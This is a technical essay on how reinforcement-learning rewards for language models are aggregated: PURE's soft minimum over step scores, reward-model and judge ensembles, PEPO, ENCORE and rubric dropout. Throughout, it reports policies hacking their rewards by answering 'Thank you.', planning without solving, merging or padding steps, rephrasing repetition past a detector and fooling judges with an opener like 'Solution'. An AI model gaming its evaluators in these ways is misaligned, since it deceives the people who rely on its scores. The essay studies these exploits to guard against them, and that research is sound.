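Cheng and colleagues set $T$ to 0.1. The transformed scores of a whole solution add up to the softmax-weighted average, so in PURE, too, improving a good step can slightly lower the total. In a blog post on PURE, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) say they did not multiply the scores because their scorer gives bad steps negative scores, which don't work in a product, and because the product of many scores below 1 shrinks toward zero in long solutions.

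One solution from their training runs has nine steps. The first three plan the work and the other six carry it out. The table shows the returns before any baseline or KL penalty (the values at $T = 0.1$ follow from the published scores):

| Step | Score | Return with the sum | Return at T = 0.1 | Return with the strict minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
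| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.58 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.58 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.01 | 0 |

With the sum, training makes the planning steps more likely and the solving steps less likely. With the soft minimum, it makes all nine steps of the solution less likely. Policies trained with the sum learned to plan without solving. When asked to compute a trigonometric expression, one policy wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to use and never put in a number.

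### The training comparison

Cheng and colleagues trained three policies on about 8,000 of the harder problems in the MATH dataset, sampling eight solutions per problem. Their scorer had learned from human labels of individual steps. Some runs also used *verifiable rewards*, which give one point if the final answer matches the known answer. These are the average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks, at each run's best checkpoint (in percent):

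| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 39.5 | 38.6 | 33.5 |
| Verifiable rewards for all problems | 48.3 | 43.8 | 40.6 |
| Soft minimum of step scores | 49.3 | 45.6 | 40.3 |
| Soft minimum, plus verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | 47.6 | 43.3 |

With the sum, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed around step 25, and by step 80 its average accuracy had fallen to about 30, well below the untrained model's. Training collapsed even when a tenth of the problems had verifiable rewards. But in *Logs of PURE*, the researchers' published training records, training with the sum was stable when all 8,000 problems had verifiable rewards. Accuracy reached 51.2, about the same as with the soft minimum under the same condition (50.9). The choice between the sum and the soft minimum therefore mattered most when the policy depended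 mainly on the scorer.

The reported average is 49.3, but the five benchmark scores behind it average 48.3, the same as with verifiable rewards alone. The rise to 53.3 comes almost entirely from one small test, AMC23, where accuracy went from 60.0% to 82.5%, or nine more correct answers out of 40. The average on the other four benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points. The other two policies gained 2 and 3 points from the extra answers, spread more evenly across the benchmarks.

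Accuracy also did not rise steadily with the number of known answers. The averages were 48.3 with answers for 80 of the 8,000 problems, 53.3 with 800 and 50.9 with all 8,000. A run with answers for 8,000 of 80,000 problems, the same proportion as 800 of 8,000, reached 49.4. The evidence that the answers made training more stable is stronger. Training with the soft minimum alone broke down around step 270, while the run with answers for a tenth of the problems remained stable for all 500 steps.

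Cheng and colleagues also compared temperatures, training Qwen2.5-7B for 230 steps with each. The average scores were 42.8 at $T = 0.01$, 45.6 at 0.1 and 42.8 at 1. This is weak evidence for 0.1, because four problems on two small tests account for most of its lead over 0.01. The scores listed for 0.1 also match those of the main run without verifiable rewards on all five benchmarks, although the temperature comparison was supposed to include verifiable rewards. One set was probably copied by mistake.

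The result at $T = 1$ may be more informative. The formula is a much softer minimum at that temperature, and gives the nine-step solution −0.14, compared with a plain average of 0.28 and a minimum of −0.70. The policy still improved on the untrained model, which suggests that part of PURE's benefit comes from a total that doesn't grow with the number of steps, rather than from focusing closely on the worst step.

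### "Thank you." as a solution

When the soft minimum broke down around step 270, the scorer's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The same thing eventually happened in every run without verifiable rewards.

The scorer fails here because it scores each step using only the problem and the preceding text. When it scores "Thank you.", its input doesn't show whether more steps will follow, and the phrase contains no mathematical error. Taking the minimum favors such short answers because adding a step can lower the lowest score but never raise it. If step scores were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the minimum would average 0.5 for a one-step answer and 0.1 for a nine-step answer.

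Another exploit, in an early version of PURE, came from the baseline, which subtracted the other solutions' average step score once for every step. With a baseline of 0.1, a solution whose transformed scores add up to 0.6 would get 0.4 if it had two steps but −0.2 if it had eight. Since a blank line marks a new step, the policy stopped writing blank lines and wrote long solutions as a single step, which prevented the scorer from checking the parts separately. Cheng and colleagues fixed this with a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps in the solution.

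Verifiable rewards did not prevent every failure either. In one run that combined them with doubled step scores, Qwen2.5-7B began writing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the correct answer, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving these solutions no credit for their correct answers hardly helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

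### Tests by other researchers

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, reran PURE's code with three random seeds and two new scorers. Both scorers used the same network and solutions. One learned from human labels, and the other learned without labels, from the probabilities a general language model gave to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks. An asterisk means that in at least one run the policy hacked the reward before training ended, so the score comes from the last usable checkpoint.

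| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable rewards only | 52.6 | 47.7 | 43.2 |
| Supervised scorer | collapsed | collapsed | 45.8* |
| Supervised scorer, plus answers for a tenth | collapsed | 47.2* | 46.5* |
| Unsupervised scorer | 54.3 | 48.6* | 47.3 |
| Unsupervised scorer, plus answers for a tenth | 54.1 | 48.2* | 47.2 |

With the supervised scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 steps, despite the soft minimum. The learning rate was twice what Cheng and colleagues used without verifiable rewards, which may have sped up the collapse. But both teams used the same rate when a tenth of the problems had answers, and those runs also ended in hacking with the supervised scorer. With the unsupervised scorer, both Math models finished training without signs of hacking, and the extra answers added no benefit. So a few verifiable rewards,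 which stabilized training in PURE's experiments, don't do so with every scorer.

The more robust, unsupervised scorer was less accurate than PURE's own. It averaged 48.4 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find the first error in a solution, compared with 57.5 for PURE's. Qwen2.5-7B still hacked the unsupervised scorer after about 100 training steps, by writing one sensible reasoning step and stopping. This happened in PURE's own code, so the early baseline may not be the only cause of one-step answers.

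In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a different set of problems. Without verifiable rewards, PURE averaged 42.2 percent over six benchmarks, compared with 36.9 percent for a sum of ordinary step scores. Training on the sum led to long answers that repeated the same lines, and the reward rose as accuracy fell. Differences between the scorers may explain part of PURE's lead.

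Their own method, CRM, did better still, at 48.5 percent, and it uses a sum. Its scorer estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ is the first mistake if all earlier steps were right, and the step's reward is $\log(1-h_t)$. The rewards add up to

$$\sum_t \log(1-h_t) = \log \prod_t (1-h_t),$$

the logarithm of the estimated probability that the solution contains no mistake. No reward is above zero, so extra steps can't raise the total. But taking logarithms of ordinary step scores wasn't enough. Policies trained that way wrote shorter and shorter answers, probably because fewer steps meant fewer penalties. CRM's scores without the logarithm failed too, so the method seems to need both its scorer and its formula.

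PURE's experiments don't include a plain average, but Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared one with the strict minimum in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*. Their method, PROSE, trains a model on multiple-choice medical questions without using the correct answers, and scores each reasoning step with a medical process reward model. On the MedQA exam questions, training with the minimum raised accuracy by 8.5 points over the untrained model, while training with the average left accuracy 0.9 points below the untrained model. The reward came close to its maximum of 1 with the average but leveled off around 0.74 with the minimum.

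PROSE also gives zero reward to any response without a readable final answer, because the policy could otherwise learn to write reasoning that scores well without ever choosing an option. This check is equivalent to adding a pass/fail rule's score to the step scores and taking the minimum.

### From steps to rules

The sum's rapid collapse probably makes averaging rules look more dangerous than it is. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the failure to high-scoring steps compensating for low-scoring ones. But a policy can also increase a sum by writing more steps. Ten steps that each score 0.8 earn twice as much as five, even if none of them makes up for a mistake. Averaging over a fixed list of rules doesn't create this incentive, because the policy can't add rules to the list.

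A policy can exploit the average of step scores in a similar way. A solution with one step at 0.2 and one at 1.0 averages 0.6, and eight more perfect steps raise that to 0.92. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports this kind of padding. When the average step score made up 40 percent of the reward, the number of steps kept growing during training. With ten equally weighted rules, each rule counts for a tenth however long the answer is. But a high score on one rule can still make up for a low score on another, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found this harmful with a fixed list of criteria for each prompt.

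The minimum also suits mathematical steps better than it suits most rules. One wrong step usually invalidates the steps that depend on it, and a solution with a wrong final answer must contain a mistake. Jia and colleagues use this idea to train a step scorer from solutions labeled only by their final answers. By contrast, an answer that breaks a rule about tone can still be correct and useful, so its lowest score is a weaker measure of its overall value.

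PURE also uses the location of the worst step, which a reward for a whole response doesn't include. This lets it penalize the steps that led up to the worst one and leave the later ones almost untouched. A broken rule often has no single location in the text, and ordinary GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. PROSE is closer to the usual setup for rules because it gives each response one reward, its lowest score, and trains with GRPO.

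A list of rules may protect against empty answers better than a step scorer does. "Thank you." would score well for politeness, brevity and safety, but a working completeness model would give it a low score, so the minimum would also be low. The step scorer checks only whether the steps written so far are correct, and PURE's soft minimum does not require the policy to finish the solution.

The step experiments can't show whether a minimum steers the policy toward the least robust of several rule models, because one scorer judges every reasoning step. Using one scorer also avoids most of the problems of comparing scores on different scales. But Gadetsky and colleagues varied the scorer while keeping the soft minimum the same. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the choice of scorer determined whether training collapsed within 50 training steps or ran to the end without visible hacking.

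## Protecting the least robust rule model and choosing the temperature

A minimum protects well against a model that scores too high when several models score the same rule. Suppose a response deserves a score of $c$ on a rule, and model $j$ makes an error $e_j$. Then

$$\min_j (c + e_j) = c + \min_j e_j,$$

so the minimum exceeds the true score only if every model's error is positive. One accurate model is enough to block an overestimate, provided that it stays accurate on the responses the policy learns to write and that all the models use the same scale.

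A minimum over different rules lacks this property, because each rule has its own true score and usually only one model to measure it. The earlier response deserves 0.8 for clarity, 0.3 for evidence and 0.7 for brevity. If a stock phrase raises its evidence score to 0.8, the minimum rises from 0.3 to 0.7, and the clarity and brevity models can't reveal the error, however accurate they are. A second evidence model that still gave 0.3 would keep the minimum at 0.3.

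### Several models per rule, then a minimum across rules

A designer can combine the two by merging the scores of several models for each rule and then taking the minimum across rules. The merging can use an average, a median or another minimum. Suppose three models score evidence, and the phrase adds 0.5 to the score of each model that it fools. The aggregate reward is then:

| Evidence models fooled | Average within the rule | Median within the rule | Minimum within the rule |
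|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Two | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Three | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The minimum gives the most protection, but using it at both levels biases the reward strongly downward. The minimum of ten minimums of three scores is the lowest of 30 scores. In the earlier example of a response that deserves 0.8 on all ten rules, with errors of standard deviation 0.1, this lowers the average reward from 0.65 to 0.60. Averaging the three models' scores within each rule would instead raise it to 0.71, and taking their median would raise it to about 0.70.

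Pass/fail scores show the drawback of taking a minimum across judges more clearly. If each judge wrongly rejects 5 percent of met criteria, a fully compliant response has a 60 percent chance of passing ten rules with one judge per rule. That chance falls to 21 percent if three independent judges must all agree that each rule is met, and rises to 93 percent if a majority of the three is enough. A median or majority vote therefore seems a sensible default within a rule. A minimum is worth using mainly for rules where a false pass would do serious harm.

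If a soft minimum uses the log-mean-exp with the same temperature at both levels (across the models for each rule, then across rules), and every rule has the same number of models, the result is the log-mean-exp of all the scores. Disagreement between models about one rule is then treated like a difference between two rules. A designer worried about overrating can use a lower temperature within rules than across them. This is reasoning from the formulas, and no published experiment appears to have tested the two levels together.

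### The early ensemble experiments

Researchers first tested such ensembles on general preferences, with no separate rules. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) labeled pairs of responses with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which served as a stand-in for the truth. In some experiments, they flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same labels with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

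One test used best-of-n sampling, generating up to 12,500 responses per prompt and picking the one with the highest combined score. As the number of responses grew, the true score never declined with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did decline with the average when the labels were noisy. All three ensembles still beat single reward models, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones.

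The other test trained a policy for 3,000 steps with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that GRPO builds on. Taking the minimum reduced the late decline in the true score, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model required 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance.

Coste and colleagues also measured the variance across the five models' scores during training on noisy labels. It grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the average score, but only by about 20 percent with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the average had apparently moved toward responses that only some of the models scored too high. Ensembles of four and five models worked about equally well, and an ensemble of three did worse.

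This setup favors ensembles. The flipped labels were random, so they didn't train the reward models to favor any particular feature, whereas human raters may share a preference for long or confident answers. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and reached less favorable conclusions about ensembles. They pretrained five language models and fine-tuned each one five times per task, producing 25 reward models per task. Models that shared a pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses. In a test on Reddit posts, the summary that a single reward model scored highest among several beat the untrained policy's summary 85.3 percent of the time. Averaging the scores of five models raised this to 87.3 percent if they shared a pretraining run and 90 percent if they didn't.

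Even the more diverse ensembles had exploits in common:

- Policies trained for helpfulness learned to write lists. About 8 percent of the responses in the preference data were lists, compared with roughly half of the trained policy's responses.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post.
- Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries with few numbers, which left less to get wrong.

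The ensembles in this analysis used the average. Using the minimum instead might have reduced the lists, since only three of the five reward models led to lists at that rate when used alone. It would hardly have helped with the short summaries, which every member encouraged. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for borderline cases but not for responses far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

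### Errors that every model shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the limit mathematically. Split each model's error into a part $c$ that all models share and an individual part $u_j$, with all the parts independent. (Here $c$ is an error and no longer the true score.) For $J$ models,

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u).$$

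Adding models reduces only the individual part of the error, $u_j$. Disagreement between models also depends only on this part, so models can agree closely while all of them are wrong. Taking the minimum doesn't remove the shared error $c$ either, because the minimum equals the true score plus $c$ plus the lowest $u_j$.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the shared error can't be detected from scores alone. If every response's true quality were higher by some amount and every model's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be identical. Detecting it requires outside information, such as a program that checks the answer.

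Recent measurements suggest that language models used as judges share many errors. If the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then $J$ judges are worth

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones when their scores are averaged. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a value of 2.2 for nine judges, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 3.5 for ten. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent judges. Error correlations there averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a judge from a new family adds more than a new prompt for an old one. But $J_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is less than three even at a correlation of 0.34.

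The protection a minimum gives depends on how often all the judges overrate the same response. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports a related measure, finding that all nine judges were wrong on 5.1 percent of its 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Training pushes a policy toward cases like these, so their share among ordinary responses may understate the danger.

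Some shared weaknesses are simple. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges from many model families could accept an answer that contained only an opener such as "Solution", even when they had a reference answer to compare it with. The researchers addressed this by adding examples of the exploit to a judge's training data. This repairs a known weakness, whereas adding another judge with the same weakness would not help.

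Training experiments show the same limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on grade-school math problems with one judge or several. The reward rose more smoothly with several judges, but in both cases it kept rising late in training while accuracy fell. Judges can also be too cautious in the same way. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that doubts common to the judges became refusals in the trained policy, and that a jury of judges didn't remove them. Taking the minimum across rules would make such a shared error especially harmful, because the low scores would often set the reward.

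Running an ensemble also takes more compute than running one model. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trains one reward model with eight parallel copies of some of its layers, then merges the copies by averaging their parameters. A small policy trained with PPO on the merged model's scores was generally rated higher by a larger reference model than one trained on the average, minimum or variance-penalized score of four separate reward models. But on pairs of responses labeled for helpfulness, the merged model chose the preferred response only 57.6 percent of the time, and the three ensembles about 55 percent. Because these reward models were so weak, the result may not hold for good judges.

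### Pessimism without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The policy itself implies a reward for each response, which depends on how much more likely the response is under the policy than under the starting model. Policies can over-optimize this implied reward too.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) describes PEPO, a method that applies a minimum to the policies themselves. PEPO splits the preference data into $L$ separate parts and trains one policy on each. Apart from a correction for each prompt, it gives every response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the $L$ policies assigns to it. Suppose two policies give three responses probabilities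 of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The minimums are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 after rescaling. The second response is now the most likely because both policies gave it a moderate probability, although neither ranked it first.

PEPO can sample without computing the rescaling over all possible texts, which would be infeasible. It draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives that response, divided by the probability given by the policy that produced it. This takes many attempts if the policies disagree strongly. Most of the experiments used a faster version that applies the minimum token by token.

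With ordinary DPO, the policies' win rates against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, while with PEPO they rose and leveled off. At each method's best point, PEPO won 76.1 percent of comparisons for a Llama policy and 87.2 percent for Mistral 7B, compared with 70.7 and 82.8 percent for the better of two other pessimistic methods.

More pessimism wasn't always better. Three parts were enough for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter policies, and splitting the data further made those smaller policies worse because each one learned from less data. Based on theory that covers only finite sets of prompts and responses, Barla and colleagues recommend the smallest $L$ that still makes the estimate pessimistic. Using separate data also can't remove a bias that affects all the labels.

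PEPO suits the last stage of training because it produces a sampling procedure rather than a single model that can be trained further. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on fixed data, which keeps a policy close to its starting point, can increase reward hacking during later reinforcement learning. This is a reason for caution about using such training at earlier stages.

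### Weighting rules by reliability

Designers who can't afford several models per rule can give less weight to unreliable ones. Li and colleagues, who trained the scorer with ten safety rules, propose a method called ENCORE that needs no extra labels. It computes the entropy $H_k$ of the ratings on each rule, which is high when the ratings spread evenly over the scale and low when they concentrate on a few values. The weights are

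$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is ENCORE's own temperature, with a default of 2. A rule whose entropy is higher by 1 gets about 0.61 times the weight.

The method relies on a negative correlation between a rule's entropy and its accuracy at picking the response that people preferred. Across the ten rules, the correlation was −0.84 on one safety dataset and −0.96 on another. ENCORE also ranked pairs of responses on a safety benchmark better than equal weights did.

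But a rule model that is accurate on existing pairs may still be exploited by a policy in training. A safety model that gives 0.9 to nearly everything has very low entropy, so ENCORE would give it a large weight. If a policy learned to exploit one rule model, the scores on that rule would bunch near the top and their entropy would fall. Recomputing the weights during training could then give the exploited model more influence. A designer could avoid this by setting the weights from a held-out judge's error rates instead.

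Reliability weights work with the log-mean-exp but, like importance weights, lose their effect at low temperatures. Lowering a rule's weight also weakens the incentive to follow that rule, so it is better to improve an unreliable safety model than to reduce its weight.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* tests a remedy that doesn't require knowing how reliable each criterion is. At each training step, the method leaves out a random share of a prompt's criteria and computes the weighted average of the rest. All responses in a group are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. An exploit that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only in the steps that include that criterion.

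The researchers trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge for evaluation. These are the averages over steps 400 to 600 for the largest policy, with 8 billion parameters (in percent):

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: stronger judge's score | Medicine: overclaim | Science: stronger judge's score | Science: overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
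| About 30 percent | 29.2 | 38.9 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| About 50 percent | 30.1 | 37.2 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropping 60 percent of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Dropout mostly slows the late decline and adds little to a policy's best score. In science, the policy trained without dropout peaked at 67.5, about 10 points above the late average of the best dropout run, so stopping training at the peak would have helped more than dropout did.

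Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria measure the same thing, dropping each with probability 0.5 removes all three only 12.5 percent of the time. A variant that groups similar criteria and drops them together improved the stronger judge's scores further. POW3R, which raises the weight of criteria on which responses differ, scored 27.0 in the medical test, worse than no intervention. The researchers suspect that POW3R concentrates training on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

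That explanation also counts against the minimum, which concentrates the reward even more. But the study didn't test a minimum, and in Montero and colleagues' comparison the strict minimum ended up no worse than the average.

Dropout would change a minimum more than it changes an average. With five of ten rules dropped at random, the lowest score sets the reward in 50 percent of steps, the second-lowest in 28 percent and the third-lowest in 14 percent. Averaged over steps, the strict minimum becomes a kind of soft minimum, and fooling the binding rule's model raises the reward only half the time. But a dangerous answer goes unpunished whenever the safety rule is dropped, so a designer should exempt essential rules from dropout. This argument is also untested.

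### Held-out judges and a log of the binding rule

Exploits are easier to catch with a judge that plays no part in the reward. *Rubric Dropout* used a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, too much to score every response but affordable every 20 steps. The paper looked for the point where the two judges' scores diverge. A constant bias toward strictness or leniency in either judge can't make one score fall while the other rises.

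Held-out judges need to be independent as well as accurate. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and a prompted language model that wasn't. The prompted model detected more reward hacking. Afrin and Shihab show that an error in a single reference judge is indistinguishable from an error shared by all the judges it is used to check. They recommend using two references that work differently, such as a program and a language model.

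Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write ten answers, and measure how much less probability the same policy assigns to those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In four training runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reward from their panel of strong judges, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it was no use for deciding when to stop. However, the measure covers the whole rubric and can't identify which rule model the policy is exploiting.

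With minimum aggregation, developers can get more specific information by logging how often each rule has the lowest score. For a soft minimum, they can log each rule's average weight. Comparing the log with a held-out judge's scores for each rule should help separate several situations:

| Log of the binding rule | Held-out judge's scores on that rule | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Binds less and less often | Rising | The policy is following the rule better |
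| Binds less and less often | Flat or falling | The policy is fooling the rule model |
| Binds almost always, with nearly equal scores | High | The rule model has a low ceiling |
| Hardly ever binds | Low | The rule model overrates responses |

The audit should cover rules that have recently stopped binding, as well as the binding score of each response. Auditing only the binding scores would be cheaper, since with ten rules it takes a tenth of the judgments, but it would miss successful exploits, because an exploited model's score rises and its rule stops binding. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly check the criteria that the training judge has newly begun to credit. The table is untested, but Montero and colleagues recorded the weights for a corrupted criterion, which shows that such a log is practical.

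Developers can also limit how much a policy exploits a judge's weaknesses. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a policy fooled a small judge of math answers by adding brackets and HTML tags. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this, but a penalty on large gradients gave better final results. A weaker judge with the gradient penalty led to the same accuracy as a stronger judge without it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a learned penalty for unusual responses from the reward model's score when choosing among many responses. This targets the unfamiliar responses for which ensemble members tend to agree on the wrong score.

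### Choosing the temperature

Lowering the temperature makes it more expensive to trade a rule away, but it also increases the payoff from fooling the binding rule's model. For the log-mean-exp, one formula connects the two effects. Suppose the lowest of $m$ scores is a gap $g$ below the others, which are equal. With the exchange rate $X = e^{g/\tau}$ from before, the weight on the lowest score is

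$$w_{\text{low}} = \frac{X}{X + m - 1}.$$

This weight is also the gain in reward per point of small increase in the lowest score, whether the increase is real or faked. For a gap of 0.3:

| Exchange rate | Temperature | Weight on the lowest of 4 scores | Weight on the lowest of 10 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | Very large | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
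| 27 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

With ten rules, an exchange rate of 9 makes a small exploit of the binding rule's model five times as valuable as it is under the average. No temperature offers the protection without this side effect, but a designer can choose one that is no stricter than necessary. Three properties of the scores can guide that choice.

The gaps between rule scores set an upper limit on the temperature. The designer chooses a shortfall and the lowest exchange rate at which higher scores on other rules may make up for it. If a safety score 0.6 below the others should have an exchange rate of at least 10, the temperature can be at most $0.6/\log 10$, or about 0.26.

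Noise in the scores sets a lower limit on the temperature. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two scores with the same true value has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The temperature must be at least $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma/\log 2$, or about $2\sigma$, to keep a typical difference from more than doubling one rule's weight relative to the other's. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the lower limit is 0.20, so any temperature from 0.20 to 0.26 meets both conditions. With $\sigma = 0.15$, the lower limit is 0.31 and no temperature meets both. Averaging three independent judgments per rule would lower the limit to 0.18, but averaging would help much less if the judges shared most of their errors.

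The rule models' robustness determines which temperature in that range to choose, or whether to use a low temperature at all. A rough measure of the danger from each rule model is its rule's average weight during training multiplied by how far an available trick can raise its score. If an evidence rule has an average weight of 0.6 and a trick raises its score by 0.5, the product is 0.30. Raising the temperature until the weight falls to 0.2 would reduce the product to 0.10, but would also make it easier to sacrifice evidence for higher scores on other rules. Adding a second evidence model that limits the trick to 0.1 would reduce the product to 0.06 without weakening the protection against that trade. It is better to repair the rule model first and raise the temperature only if that fails.

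Designers can estimate before training how much such tricks could inflate each rule's score. For each rule, they sample many responses from the starting policy, pick the one that the rule model scores highest, and compare its score with a held-out judge's. Afrin and Shihab show that, if large errors are rare enough, the expected overestimate grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of responses. Going from 4 responses to 64 therefore raises this limit by a factor of only 1.7. The test can't detect tricks that the policy learns only during training.

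If rule models differ greatly in robustness, a single temperature may be a poor compromise. A designer could apply a low temperature to rules that a program can check, such as a word limit, and average the scores of rules that depend on an easily fooled judge. The money for extra models is best spent on essential rules with weak judges, which fit neither group.

Experiments have tested little of this. Hahami and colleagues derive general advice for combining several models of one reward. They conclude that the average is enough under a strong KL penalty, while the minimum suits models that could be wrong by any amount. PURE's comparison of three temperatures for reasoning steps was too small to settle much. No study appears to have varied the temperature while tracking how often a policy exploits a rule model known to be weak.

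Montero and colleagues lowered the temperature during training, which raised the exchange rate for a gap of one standard deviation from 1.6 to 7.4. Starting with a high temperature lets the policy learn from all the rules before the weakest one dominates. But in the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues and in *Rubric Dropout*, quality began to fall only after about 200 steps, so a falling temperature would put the most weight on the lowest score when exploits become common. The schedule still gave the best final scores, but Montero and colleagues didn't compare it with a constant temperature, so the benefit may come from the soft minimum alone.
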